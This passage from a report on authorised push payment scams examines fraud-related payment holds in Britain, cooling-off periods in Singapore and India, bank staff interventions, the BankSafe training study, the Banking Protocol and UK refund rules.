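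| Delay | Who starts it | Who can end it early | What should happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | The bank, whenever any customer does something it classes as risky | Usually nobody, though some schemes let the customer skip it | The customer has second thoughts, or notices a change she didn't make |
| Hold | The bank, because it suspects this payment | The bank, once it decides to pay or refuse | The bank questions the customer and makes enquiries |
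| Postponement | The customer | The customer | She checks the request or asks someone about it |

### Britain's four-day hold

British banks used to have until the end of the next business day to get most payments to the payee's account, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains. A bank could therefore hold a payment overnight but might run out of time in a complicated case. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to wait longer if they suspect fraud. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, sets out the conditions in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024).

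Joan ordered her £4,000 payment on a Thursday. If her bank counts that as the day it received the order, it has until the end of Friday to establish "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone else's fraud or dishonesty led to the payment. If it does, it can hold the money until the end of the following Wednesday, the fourth business day after the order. People often call this a 72-hour hold because it adds three business days to the old limit, but with the weekend included, Joan could wait about six days.

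Reasonable grounds have to rest on facts rather than speculation, but the bank doesn't need to know that the payment is a scam. The FCA warns that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious and may justify only a closer look. Banks can consider their software's results, but the guidance sets no score above which a hold is lawful. Because most alerts are wrong, an alert alone would probably be a weak basis for holding someone's money for days.

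The bank can use the extra time only to contact the customer or others who may help, such as the police or the receiving bank. Once it establishes that it should make the payment, it must do so. It can't keep Joan waiting until Wednesday just to let her calm down. According to the law blog Regulation Tomorrow, one aim of the rule is to "break the spell" of the fraudster, but the bank has to do that through its enquiries. It also can't use the rule to slow down a whole category of payments, such as every transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange.

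By the end of Friday, the bank must also tell Joan that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from her. It can stay silent if telling her would be unlawful or if it suspects she is involved in the fraud. The £4,000 stays in her account, but she can't spend it.

The FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) makes clear that the rule allows banks to delay payments but doesn't require them to. It covers only payments that the payer starts, in sterling and within the UK.

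### No count of holds

There is no market-wide figure for how many payments British banks have held under the rule, or how many of those were scams. Banks should have the data, because the FCA expects them to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, its value and whether they eventually made it. The FCA planned to collect information through its ordinary supervision first and consult on permanent monitoring later. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, had already said the plan for monitoring and evaluation could be stronger.

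Firms described their payment holds to Frontier Economics in general terms and did not give comparable hold rates. One payment firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it held more payments at first, then resolved them faster and held fewer genuine ones. Neither description shows how many victims kept their money.

Total losses don't show whether holds reduce scams either. The hold power began about three weeks after the reimbursement requirement, so any effect it had on scams in the following year is mixed up with the effect of that larger change. Losses have since risen, but they might have risen further without holds.

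Refusing a payment after a hold may also fail to save the money. Respondents to the FCA's consultation warned that a victim who trusts the scammer could pay through another bank. They wanted to use the hold to talk the victim out of paying, and the FCA confirmed that the rule doesn't prevent this.

### Waiting periods in Singapore and India

Singapore requires a wait of at least 12 hours after certain risky actions, such as activating digital banking on a new device or resetting important login details, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026). During the wait, the customer's bank may block or limit outgoing payments.

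A wait after a change of device is most useful against a thief who has stolen someone's login details and is setting up the account on another phone, because the real owner has 12 hours to notice. The wait does less when a scammer persuades a customer to pay from her usual phone. The RBI says Singapore's wait also applies to a first transfer to a new payee, which would cover many more APP scams. The RBI gives no results for Singapore's scheme or for the cooling-off periods that Swedish banks announced in May 2024.

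In April 2026, the RBI proposed a one-hour wait for payments of ₹10,000 (less than £100) or more by individuals and small firms, with payments to merchants exempt. Customers could cancel a payment during the hour, and the bank would ask them to reconfirm any that looked suspicious. Payments above ₹10,000 made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so the RBI could leave smaller payments instant and still target nearly all the losses.

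She could also skip the wait for an urgent payment, or exempt a payee altogether. The RBI acknowledged that scammers might persuade victims to use these options. Mr C's caller probably told him how to answer his bank's questions, and could just as easily have told him to mark the payment as urgent.

The RBI appears to have abandoned the compulsory one-hour delay. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reported on 23 November that the RBI had dropped the delay from its new draft rules. Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) still listed delayed credit as an option on 1 December, but its list closely matches the one in the April paper, so the article probably describes the earlier proposals.

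Under the new draft, customers can nominate a trusted person to approve transfers above a limit the customer sets. The bank cancels a transfer if that person doesn't approve it within an hour, whereas under the April proposal a payment would have gone through unless the customer cancelled it. Someone like Mr A, whose caller had sworn him to secrecy, would also have to involve a person the scammer hadn't been coaching.

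The scheme has two large gaps. It is voluntary, and it doesn't cover the Unified Payments Interface, India's main instant payment system, so a scammer can ask for the money that way. The April version would have been compulsory for people aged 70 and over and for people with disabilities. They would have had to wait 24 hours to change their trusted person or opt out, making it harder for a scammer to talk them into either during one phone call.

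The draft would also let customers choose restrictions in advance, according to MK's *RBI draft*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer. They could cap their daily payments, turn off a payment channel for certain hours, or press a "Stop Switch" that blocks any new payment they try to make. A customer could set these up while she is calm. But to turn payments back on, she would only have to prove who she is, which a deceived customer can do. The RBI is taking comments until 14 December 2026 and proposes to start most of the rules in July 2027.

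### A day for crypto, 30 seconds for a phone call

Under the FCA's 2023 rules on advertising cryptocurrency, people investing with a firm for the first time must wait 24 hours before they can act on its offer, then confirm that they want to continue. The FCA designed the rule for people tempted into a risky investment on impulse. It may also interrupt a scam in which the victim buys cryptocurrency from a legitimate firm and sends it to a criminal. But the wait applies only at the start of a customer's dealings with a firm, and a sham firm has no reason to impose it.

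Google's pause for Android phones is much shorter. Google began testing it in Britain in 2025 with some banking apps. If someone opens one of these apps while sharing their screen on a call with a number that isn't in their contacts, the phone warns them of a possible scam and makes them wait 30 seconds before they can carry on. The warning includes a button that ends the call and stops the screen sharing. Google said the feature had helped thousands of people end such calls, but without a comparison group, it's unclear how many would have hung up anyway.

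The Android pause responds to a call from a stranger who can see the screen, which the bank may not know about. A phone can detect the call without relying on the customer's answers, which the scammer may have dictated. A scammer can easily talk through a 30-second wait, so the warning and the button probably matter more than the delay.

### What can change while the money waits

The clearest advantage of a delay is that the bank still has the money, so if it cancels the payment, the customer keeps all of it. When British victims claimed refunds under the reimbursement requirement for payments that had already gone through, receiving banks returned only 16% of the value of the claims, according to Frontier Economics. Victims' banks recovered some or all of the money in 28% of cases.

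Someone still has to discover the scam before the hold ends. Joan's builder might ring on Monday about his invoice, while the £4,000 is still in her account, but a one-hour hold on Thursday evening would have ended long before then. The buyer of a car that doesn't exist may find out only after the delivery date, and the victim of a false investment may not find out for years.

During a delay, the bank might discover the fraud before the customer does. It can ask the receiving bank how old the account is or whether other customers have reported that account. But the bank needs enough staff to do this. When analysts were scarce in a simulation of Brazil's payment system, most alerts expired unreviewed, so those holds only made customers wait. British firms also told the FCA in 2024 that they had no legal framework or shared system for exchanging information about a delayed payment at the time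 the customer submits it.

A delay also gives the victim time to talk to someone else. The evidence that this helps comes from individual cases, such as that of Mr C, who changed his mind soon after speaking to his wife. The Indian draft goes further than an ordinary delay by requiring another person to approve the payment. Nobody yet knows how often trusted people would spot a scam, or how often they would approve the payment because the customer sounded sure.

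Banks and regulators often emphasise the victim's emotions. The RBI argued that a wait breaks the scammer's psychological control, but it cited no test of this. The best support is a remark by a member of Santander's specialist team that some victims have doubts once they have had time to think. However, calming down doesn't correct a false belief. A woman who thinks criminals are emptying her account may be less frightened after an hour and still want to move her savings.

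Finally, a delay may make the scammer lose contact with the victim. If a caller normally needs 20 minutes to get a payment, staying on the line through an hour's wait would quadruple the time each victim takes. Some scammers would hang up, and the victim might then notice that something was wrong. But a caller can promise to ring back, and Mr A's scammer kept control of him for nearly 24 hours between payments.

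### Urgent calls and long scams

A short wait is most promising when the scammer's story has a deadline. Mr C believed someone was about to steal his company's money. If his bank had held the payment overnight, he would have seen the next morning that the money was still in the account supposedly under attack. The delay would have given him evidence against the story as well as time to think.

The scammer can also try to explain the delay, perhaps by saying that the bank has frozen the account to protect it. Mr A's caller had told him that a fraudster was working inside the bank, so a delay could fit the story. A delay helps only if it lasts longer than the caller can keep the victim both afraid and trusting.

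Romance and investment scams usually have no such deadline. A scammer who has spent three months winning someone's trust loses little by waiting another day, and the victim may sincerely tell the bank that she has thought about the payment for weeks. Operators of fake trading platforms even get victims used to delays by citing "compliance reviews" when the victims ask to withdraw money.

These scams also tend to involve several payments. A cooling-off period after adding a payee delays only the first, often small, payment if the rest go to the same account. The bank could hold a later, larger payment, but by then the victim has more money at stake and more reason to believe the scammer. Waiting alone would probably do little to help her, so the bank would need to use the hold to find new information, such as a report from another victim.

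This argument is based on how the scams work and on a handful of cases. To test it, a bank would have to apply the same delay to different types of scam and compare the results.

### A Chinese trial of waiting against checking

A trial in China could have provided some of the missing evidence. Li and Meng (2023), in *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, registered a plan to assign about 150,000 users of a major payment platform at random to five interventions, with about 30,000 in each group:

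- a general warning, the same for everyone;
- a personalised warning based on the purpose of the payment and the recipient;
- a spoken warning from an AI customer service agent, if the user agreed to hear it;
- a cooling-off period, typically of 15 minutes;
- a block that the user could lift by confirming and verifying a series of details.

Users could skip the 15-minute delay by passing an identity check and a manual review. A victim of an APP scam would pass the identity check because she is the account holder. The manual review might catch the scam if the reviewer asks about the payment.

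The most interesting comparison is between the last two interventions, the wait and the block. Both stop the payment at first, but with the wait the user mainly has to let time pass, while the block requires her to do something. If the wait led to fewer frauds than the block, that would suggest time itself helps. The researchers planned to record completed payments, fraud complaints and the amount of each fraud.

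The registry lists no results and doesn't confirm that the trial took place. Li and Meng last updated the entry on 10 August 2023, three days before the planned start, and it still describes the trial as "in development".

Even with results, small differences would have been hard to detect. The plan included low-risk users as well as users whose payments had triggered the platform's controls. If half of each group were higher-risk and had frauds at the rate seen under Alipay's old warning, 24 per 10,000, those 15,000 users would have had about 36 frauds. An intervention that prevented 30% of them would leave about 25, and chance could easily produce a gap that size. The trial was also due to last less than a week, so it was better suited to scams that victims discover quickly.

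### What honest customers lose

A cooling-off period needs no software to spot the scam, but it delays many more honest people. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 payments, 100,000 go to new payees, including 90 scams. Delaying all 100,000 would hold up about 1,110 honest payments for every scam. The detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of honest payments would hold up 12 or 13 for every scam it caught, though it would miss a fifth of the scams.

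The length of the wait reduces this advantage. If the cooling-off period lasted an hour and the average hold lasted two days, honest customers would wait a total of about 100,000 hours under the cooling-off period and 48,000 under the holds. An hour is a minor nuisance to most of them, but two days can make someone miss the completion date on a house. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that they worried most about businesses, because a delay can leave staff or suppliers unpaid.

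British banks must refund interest and charges that a hold directly causes. The bank would have to repay a late fee from Joan's builder, but the rule excludes wider losses, such as the builder giving her slot to another customer. Respondents told the FCA that holds could also disrupt online shopping, because a shop waiting for a direct bank payment might assume the customer had cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later.

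The Financial Ombudsman Service reported relatively few complaints about delays, according to Frontier Economics. That is mildly reassuring, but many people whose payments are needlessly held for a day won't complain to the ombudsman.

In its response to the draft law, *HMT consultation on delaying payments where fraud is suspected*, Which? supported the hold power. It wanted banks to give customers reasons specific enough to understand the delay and an easy way to discuss it. In later guidance that partly met these requests, the FCA told banks to explain the risks they had identified and said they would probably need staff whom customers could reach by phone or in a branch.

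Giving a specific reason for a hold could make it more effective as well as less annoying. Joan has nothing to check if the bank says only that it has delayed her payment "for security reasons". But if it tells her that the account isn't in her builder's name and asks her to ring him on the number she already had for him, she can find out that evening whether the account is his, and the bank can release or cancel the payment without waiting for the hold to end.

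## Tellers, phone calls and specialist teams

A hold gives bank staff time to talk to the customer, and a conversation can reveal things that a warning screen can't. In June 2026 The New York Times reported on an 81-year-old widow who had gone to a Chase branch in Scarsdale, New York, to move $9,000 into a new account. A man who seemed to be phoning from Chase had told her that criminals were targeting her savings and that the new account would keep the money safe. In IBTimes UK's retelling, *81-Year-Old Outsmarts 'Chase Bank' Scammers After Being Told To Withdraw $9,000*, the teller, Karen Battista, found no account in the customer's name. She then asked for the account number and discovered that the account belonged to a man.

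Battista warned the customer that she might never get the money back. The customer then revealed that the caller was still on the line and asked whether she should hang up. Battista told her to hang up immediately, and the customer kept her $9,000.

A name check might have found the same mismatch, but the caller could have explained it away. Battista could see that the account had another owner, say so, and answer the customer's question about the call. The customer also knew the branch staff, which helped. The scammer had suggested that they might be involved in the fraud, but she trusted them enough to go to the branch anyway.

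Another customer at the same branch withdrew $15,000 after telling staff she needed it for home repairs. In fact, scammers had convinced her that her daughter had been in a serious accident and needed money urgently. She handed over the cash and never got it back.

The widow told the truth, and Chase could check her story against its own records. But it had no record that could disprove a story about home repairs, and a cash withdrawal has no payee to look up. Staff could have asked who was doing the work, but a well-coached customer may have an answer ready, as Mr A did about his imaginary builder.

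### Twenty minutes in a private office

A woman in her sixties asked a teller at a Fifth Third branch in Columbus, Ohio, for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. She wouldn't accept a cashier's cheque or a wire transfer. India Pitts, the branch manager, saw that she was shaken and took her into a private office. Pitts had taken BankSafe, an online course from AARP, the American organisation for people aged 50 and over. AARP later published an account of the conversation.

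Pitts asked about the boat, but the woman couldn't give any details. After 20 minutes she began to explain that someone claiming to be a sheriff had phoned and threatened to arrest her for missing jury duty unless she put $15,000 into a cryptocurrency machine at a local shop.

Pitts asked the woman why the police would want her to put cash into such a machine, and put her in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police. Then Pitts asked her to fetch her phone from her car, where the caller had been on hold for 40 minutes. That made the woman wonder why a real police officer would still be on the line. Even so, she wasn't completely sure that the call was a scam until she went to the police station and officers confirmed that there was no warrant for her arrest.

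A warning screen could have described this scam, but it couldn't have asked a second question about the boat or noticed that she was upset. The conversation also gave her several separate reasons to doubt the caller, and she could check the most important one at the police station.

The type of question matters too. *Real Stories from Front Line*, by the training firm BankersHub, describes how a scammer prepared a customer it calls Alice for a withdrawal. He warned her that the bank might try to stop her and told her to say she was travelling. The teller asked "Is everything okay?" and offered a cashier's cheque instead of cash. Alice gave the travel story.

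Iwate Prefecture (2023) in Japan lists a case in which a bank clerk asked a man in his seventies how his transfer had come about. He said that someone posing as a celebrity, whom he had met on social media, had offered to teach him to invest. The clerk told him it was a scam, and he didn't send the ¥100,000. He apparently had no cover story, so one open question was enough. A coached customer can lie in response to an open question, but she may have to invent details that the scammer hasn't prepared.

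### A script for the conversation

The script below mostly follows Pitts's conversation. The second step draws on the staff-training advice in *Consumer Scams*, from the fraud-prevention company Outseer, and the sixth draws on what scammers told victims in the cases above. The script as a whole is untested.

| Step | What staff could say | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Let's sit somewhere quiet. Please end any calls and leave your phone outside." | Stop the caller from listening and supplying answers |
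| 2 | "These scams catch plenty of smart people, so I'd like to go through this with you." | Let the customer admit a doubt without feeling foolish |
| 3 | "How did this payment come about?" | Hear the story in the customer's own words, including who contacted whom first |
| 4 | "Tell me about the boat. Where did you see it?" | Find out whether the story has the details a real purchase would have |
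| 5 | "Can I look up that account?" | Compare the story with records the scammer can't change |
| 6 | "Some callers say that bank staff are crooked, or tell people what to say to us. Has anyone done that?" | Show that the bank knows the scammer's methods |
| 7 | "Why would the police want cash in a machine?" | Let the customer discover the contradiction herself |
| 8 | "Shall we ring the police station, or someone you trust?" | Bring in a person whom the scammer hasn't coached |
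| 9 | "What have you told the caller about yourself or your accounts?" | Find out what the bank now needs to protect |

The first step is to remove the phone, because a scammer who is listening can prepare the customer for the next question, as Mr A's apparently did.

The sixth step might work even if the customer says no. Mr C's caller gained credibility by predicting the bank's screens, and staff can gain it the same way by describing instructions the scammer has probably already given. A customer who has just denied being coached may still notice that the bank knew what the caller would say. A similar question didn't help Mr A, but the scammer was listening to his calls.

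Outseer also suggests telling American customers early that they will bear the loss if the payment is a scam. If staff leave this until the end, it can sound like a threat and damage the trust they have built. A British bank usually couldn't say this truthfully, because it has to refund most victims.

Intervening is harder over the phone. The adviser can't see the customer's face, or a second phone on the table. Since scammers also claim to be the bank, the adviser has to prove who she is before the customer has any reason to listen. She could ask the customer to hang up and call the number on their bank card, ideally from another phone.

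### What the BankSafe study measured

AARP tested the BankSafe training course in a six-month pilot with Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology. The course is mostly interactive videos in which the learner plays a teller and decides how to handle a suspicious request. The pilot involved 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions in 11 states.

AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) reports that employees who took the course saved customers an average of $865 per employee, compared with $70 for those who didn't. The trained group saved $900,915 in total and the untrained group $54,384. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 1,040 trained and 777 untrained employees. CUInsight's *Completing BankSafe training saves consumers, FIs nearly $1M* (2019) says that all 1,816 employees had completed the training,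 but this can't be right because about 777 of them were untrained.

According to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*, one customer avoided losing $500,000. If the trained group's total includes that case, the case makes up about 55% of the total.

| Measure | Trained | Untrained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total saved | $900,915 | $54,384 | 16.6 |
| Saved per employee | $865 | $70 | 12.4 |
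| Total without the $500,000 case | $400,915 | $54,384 | 7.4 |
| Per employee without that case | about $385 | $70 | 5.5 |

A ratio of 5.5 would still be impressive, but it wouldn't be a reliable measure of how much the training saves, because one customer's choice of branch could have reversed the result. If that customer had gone to an untrained employee who also stopped the payment, the untrained group would have saved about $713 per employee and the trained group only $385.

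It is also unclear how similar the two groups were. *The BankSafe Journey* says AARP recruited nearly 100 banks and credit unions, which had to register to take part, so they were probably more interested in the problem than most. In their summaries, AARP and Virginia Tech don't explain how they divided employees into groups, and don't mention random assignment. If keener staff, or those who dealt with more customers, were more likely to take the course, they might have saved more money than the other group even without it.

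The summaries also don't explain how staff recorded savings. Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019) says that one of the university's researchers helped create the surveys, which suggests that employees reported at least some of the results themselves. People who have just learned to spot exploitation may be more likely to record a cancelled withdrawal as a success. AARP also had an interest in the outcome. It created the course and helped run the study, and Jilenne Gunther, the head of BankSafe, co-wrote the report.

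Other results make it plausible that the training had some effect. Trained staff reported more than four times as many suspected cases, and their scores on a knowledge test rose by 133%, compared with 33% in the other group. But the summaries don't include how many of the suspicions were correct or how many honest customers had to answer questions. Trained staff could have reported more cases partly because they suspected more people.

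The study may also be less informative about scams by strangers than its publicity suggests. Gunther told Next Avenue that the perpetrator was a family member in 70% of the cases where staff saved money. A teller who sees a son pressing his mother to withdraw cash has a different task from one who must expose an unseen caller.

AARP (2026) estimates that BankSafe saved $133m in 2025. The estimate is based on self-reported account data and the average savings in the 2019 study, so any exaggeration in that study probably carries over.

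AARP's work on gift-card scams cites research in which potential victims avoided a loss more than half the time when a third party intervened. Some of them might have stopped anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many people the intervention saved, but it does suggest that many victims will listen to someone who steps in.

### Teams that handle the hardest cases

Chase and other American banks now use the half-hour BankSafe course, but a teller may rarely meet a customer under a scammer's influence. A specialist team talks to such customers every day and can learn which arguments work.

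JPMorganChase (2025) announced a Scam Interruption Team that contacts customers during a scam. Psychologists and investigators helped develop it. By June 2026 the bank was testing the use of specialists to help branch and call-centre staff with suspicious payments. It has hired a behavioural scientist, Elizabeth Huppert, to study recordings of customers' calls with scammers. PYMNTS's *Bank Tellers Play Detective in Face of Rising Fraud* reports that she found scammers often teach customers to distrust their bank.

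Huppert described her aim as "to lower the trust in the scammer" and raise trust in the bank until the customer has some doubt. This is a more modest aim than proving that the customer has been fooled. A small doubt may be enough to get the customer to wait a day or ring the real police, and what she learns then may persuade her.

Chase hasn't reported how many customers the team has contacted or how many of them stopped. The bank says it protected customers from $12bn of attempted fraud and scams in 2024, but it doesn't separate the effect of staff from that of software, or scams from unauthorised fraud.

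Santander's "Break the Spell" team and other British specialist teams do similar work, but UK Finance's annual report gives no results for any of them. Shorten's *Big banks are now providing emotional support to their customers* describes Australian teams that handle romance scams, in which the customer may have to accept that the person she loves doesn't exist. A bank could measure what specialists add by randomly assigning customers to either specialists or ordinary call-centre staff and comparing the results.

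### Calling the police to the branch

Staff at British bank branches who suspect a scam can make an emergency call to the police through the Banking Protocol. Officers then come to the branch to investigate and arrest any suspect who is still there, as UK Finance's *Expanding Banking Protocol scheme* explains. The scheme began as a London pilot in October 2016, and all 45 British police forces had joined by March 2018, according to MoneyAge's *Banking protocol stops £25m being lost to fraud*.

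In April 2025, two customers went back to their branch after paying a roofing company £16,000 for guttering. The roofers, who had cold-called them, now wanted another £15,000. They had followed the customers to the bank and were waiting outside in their van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both roofers on suspicion of fraud.

Most calls don't lead to an arrest. UK Finance says staff made 12,034 calls in 2025, which prevented £58.8m in losses and led to 136 arrests, or about 1 for every 88 calls. Early in the scheme, 3,682 calls led to 197 arrests, about 1 in 19. This may be because more scammers now work remotely. If so, police visits probably help mainly because an officer in uniform can persuade the customer that it's a scam, especially if she thinks she has been helping the police.

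| Period | Emergency calls | Losses prevented | Average per call | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12,034 | £58.8m | £4,900 | 136 |
| Since launch | more than 81,000 | £433m | about £5,300 | 1,662 |

UK Finance doesn't explain how it decides whether a call prevented a loss. If it counts the full amount the customer asked for, the total may include money that some customers later sent another way. Action Fraud's *£100 million of fraud stopped through bank branch rapid response scheme* gave a higher average of £6,077 per call for the first 16,462 calls.

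UK Finance says the Protocol prevented £58.8m of losses, which is more than the roughly £35m lost to APP scams through branches in 2025. A success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the Protocol can also stop frauds that don't involve a branch transfer. But so few APP scam payments go through branches that most victims never meet a bank employee who could call the police. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* reported that efforts to extend the scheme to telephone banking appeared to have stalled.

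Police can also warn the bank about a customer. In 2025 British forces sent banks and other payment firms 741 notices about people especially vulnerable to fraud. Staff who know about an earlier scam have good reason to spend longer on the conversation, whatever the customer says the payment is for.

### What bank staff stop in Tokyo

Japanese police also record who stopped a scam, whether a bank clerk, a shop assistant or a passer-by. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について* (2026) gives provisional figures for the first half of 2026.

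| Who intervened | Cases stopped | Money saved | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of banks and other financial institutions | 353 | ¥1,140m | ¥3.2m |
| Convenience-store staff | 343 | ¥33m | ¥97,000 |
| Everyone, including these two groups | 898 | ¥1,287m | ¥1.4m |

Bank staff stopped slightly fewer cases than in the same period of 2025 but saved 25% more money. Victims in Tokyo still lost ¥34.5bn, about 30 times as much as bank staff saved. Many of these victims had no reason to visit a branch, where staff might have intervened, because nearly half of the money left through internet banking and another 23% as cryptocurrency.

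Staff had a better chance to stop the ¥4.5bn that victims transferred at counters or cash machines, and perhaps another ¥4.5bn that victims handed over in cash or gold. The police don't separate counters from cash machines, or say how much of the cash came from a branch. So the share of scams that tellers stop is unknown, but a lot of money gets past them or never goes through them.

Japan is trying to extend some of what tellers do to other channels. Some of its cash machines can now detect that a customer is using a phone, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *「国民を詐欺から守るための総合対策 2.0」の取組状況* (2026). By the end of May 2026, 938 financial institutions had agreed to report suspicious payments quickly to local police. In 39 of the country's 47 prefectures, police also give banks details of accounts that criminals use, which helps banks find customers who may be victims. A clerk with that information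 can give a customer a specific warning, even if the customer has a convincing reason for the payment.

### When the customer has an answer for everything

Coaching is the most obvious reason that conversations fail. A scammer posing as an FBI agent had a Connecticut woman leave her phone on in her handbag so he could listen to her withdrawals. AARP's *How a Connecticut Woman Lost $165,000 in an FBI Impersonation Scam* reports that she withdrew cash nine times in six weeks and mailed it to California. She used different branches of her bank, so each teller may have seen only one or two unusual withdrawals by a customer who had an explanation.

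Shared records could expose that pattern. In the BankSafe pilot, staff who suspected exploitation added a note to the customer's account so that other branches would see it. With such a note, the third teller could have asked this customer about her earlier withdrawals, which might have been harder for her to explain than a single one.

Repeated contact also helped in a Japanese shop. In a case on the Iwate list, a man in his eighties bought electronic gift cards on a scammer's instructions. Staff didn't recognise the scam on his first two visits, but on the third an assistant noticed that he kept buying expensive cards and persuaded him to stop. Unlike a note on a shop's till, a note on a bank account can be available to staff at other branches.

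Even when staff are right, they often can only try to persuade the customer. The National Bankers Association, an American trade group, says that banks have little power to stop customers from withdrawing their own money.

### Not enough time

Pitts spent 20 minutes with her customer before the truth began to come out, and much longer counting the phone calls and follow-up. If 1 in 14 flagged payments were a scam, as in the earlier example, staff who spent 20 minutes discussing each payment would spend nearly five hours for each victim they met, and they wouldn't persuade all of those victims.

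A teller with a queue is likely to ask a quick question and accept a reasonable answer. Alice's teller correctly noticed the large withdrawal, asked about it and offered a safer alternative, but the procedure gave her no next step after Alice's plausible reply. Banks could let tellers refer such a customer to a manager or specialist without having to prove anything first, and could avoid judging staff by how quickly they serve people.

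Fewer, longer conversations may work better than many short ones. A bank can use a simple question to sort customers, but it should keep enough trained staff available for those whose answers don't fit.

### Suspecting the wrong people

Age is easy for a teller to notice and has some value as a warning sign. *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial Losses from Fraud Soar* reports that people aged 65 or over accounted for about half of Japan's 27,832 reported cases in 2025. The average victim in the BankSafe pilot was a woman in her seventies.

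But staff will miss many victims if they rely on age. In Tokyo, 47% of victims in the first half of 2026 were under 60. The BankSafe pilot can't show that older customers are the main victims, because the course taught staff to look for exploitation of older people. If tellers question mainly pensioners, their records will contain mostly pensioners, and the bank may take this as proof that tellers were right to focus on them.

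Police in Japan are studying whether to give older people lower limits at cash machines. A limit would reduce what a scammer could take in one visit, but it would also restrict many people who are in no danger. Judging risk from the conversation rather than from age is fairer to customers and probably gives staff better information. A 35-year-old who can't explain why she needs cash today should worry a teller more than an 80-year-old who has withdrawn the same amount every month for years.

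Banks need to take similar care when involving relatives. Chase is introducing a trusted contact, a person the customer chooses in advance and whom the bank may tell about certain payments. This can get a second opinion to someone a scammer has isolated. But relatives were behind most of the cases in the BankSafe pilot, so staff shouldn't assume that a son standing beside a customer is there to protect her, and they need to speak to her alone first.

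### Customers who feel insulted

Most customers staff question are honest, and the questions can sound like an accusation or a suggestion that they can't manage their own money. A victim may also take offence, which helps a scammer who has told her that the bank will be difficult. The BankSafe course includes a video of a customer who refuses to believe they are a victim. The banker lets the customer talk without agreeing, and Pitts said she found this useful when it was her word against that of supposed police officers.

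Asking everyone who makes a certain type of payment is less insulting than singling out people who look vulnerable. "We go through this with anyone taking out more than $10,000" gives the customer a reason that has nothing to do with her age. But if staff ask the same question fifty times a week, they can start to rush it and customers can start to answer automatically, so the bank needs to set the amount high enough to keep these conversations rare.

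Staff can also ask about the payment instead of the customer's judgement. If Joan took her builder's invoice to a branch, asking "Are you sure this isn't a scam?" would invite her to defend herself. The teller could instead ask an ordinary question, such as "How did you get these account details?" Her answer, that they came by email and differ from last time, would give the teller a reason to suggest ringing the builder.

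## Who bears the loss, and when a bank may refuse

Good warnings and long conversations with customers cost a bank money. How much it will spend on them depends partly on who bears the loss when a scam succeeds.

### What a bank gains from a warning

Suppose 100 customers are each about to send £2,000 to a scammer. Their bank can show them a poor warning, which stops 5 of them, or a good one, which stops 30. The table shows how much each warning saves the customers' bank compared with showing none.

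| Who pays if the customer carries on | Saving from the poor warning | Saving from the good warning |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, because she ignored a warning | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Her bank | £10,000 | £60,000 |
| Her bank and the receiving bank, half each | £5,000 | £30,000 |

The top row assumes that the bank would have refunded everyone if it had shown no warning. Any warning then saves the bank £200,000, even if nobody reads it. The bank therefore has no financial reason to improve the warning, and it has a good reason to show the warning on as many payments as possible. In the other two rows, the bank saves money only when a customer decides not to make the payment.

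Britain's earlier voluntary code came uncomfortably close to the top row. From May 2019, banks that signed it promised to refund victims of APP scams, with some exceptions, including one for customers who hadn't taken enough account of warnings. The consumer group Which? complained that banks were using this exception to refuse refunds. According to Finextra's *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings*, some victims said their bank seemed uninterested in how the scam worked and turned them down purely because they had "ignored fraud warnings".

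The code required warnings to be clear, timely and specific, but each bank decided for itself what that meant. Which? argued that banks shouldn't refuse refunds on this ground until they had shown that their warnings worked. Its evidence came from individual complaints, so it can't show how common these refusals were. Victims were still much better off with banks that had signed the code, which refunded 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, compared with 17% at other firms, according to Frontier Economics. The 17% figure excludes TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

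### The rule since October 2024

Under the reimbursement requirement, the customer's bank must normally refund her within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank can deduct an excess of up to £100. The firm that received the money then pays the bank half of the refund. If Joan lost her £4,000, her bank could refund £3,900 and collect £1,950 from the bank that held the mule account. More than 99% of eligible claims are below the cap.

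The equal split gave receiving firms a new reason to look for mule accounts. Before, they had rarely paid anything towards refunds, even if they had let a criminal open the account. But the split also means that the customer's bank saves only half the refund when it prevents a scam. In the earlier example, a £15 phone call was worth making when the chance of a scam was above 2.5%. A bank that counted only its own half of the refund would call only when the chance was above 5%.

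A bank can refuse a refund if the customer failed to meet the "standard of caution" through gross negligence. Frontier Economics lists four things the standard expects of customers:

- They consider any clear warning that the payment is probably a scam.
- They report the scam promptly, and within 13 months of the last payment.
- They answer the bank's reasonable questions about the claim.
- They report the scam to the police if asked, or let the bank do so.

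Only the first of these covers what the customer does before paying. Tapping "continue" after a warning isn't enough to prove gross negligence. The bank also can't apply the standard to a customer whose vulnerability seriously affected her ability to protect herself.

### Few refusals, and little sign of carelessness

In the rule's first year, firms rejected about 3% of claims by value, and 4% by number, for lack of caution. The most common reason was that customers hadn't answered the bank's questions after the scam, so not all of these rejections involved an ignored warning. One bank said it had never used the exception because the threshold was "extremely high".

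Most large firms rejected less than 1% of claims this way, but one firm rejected 28% by value, so the rule's wording doesn't fully protect customers from a bank that interprets it harshly.

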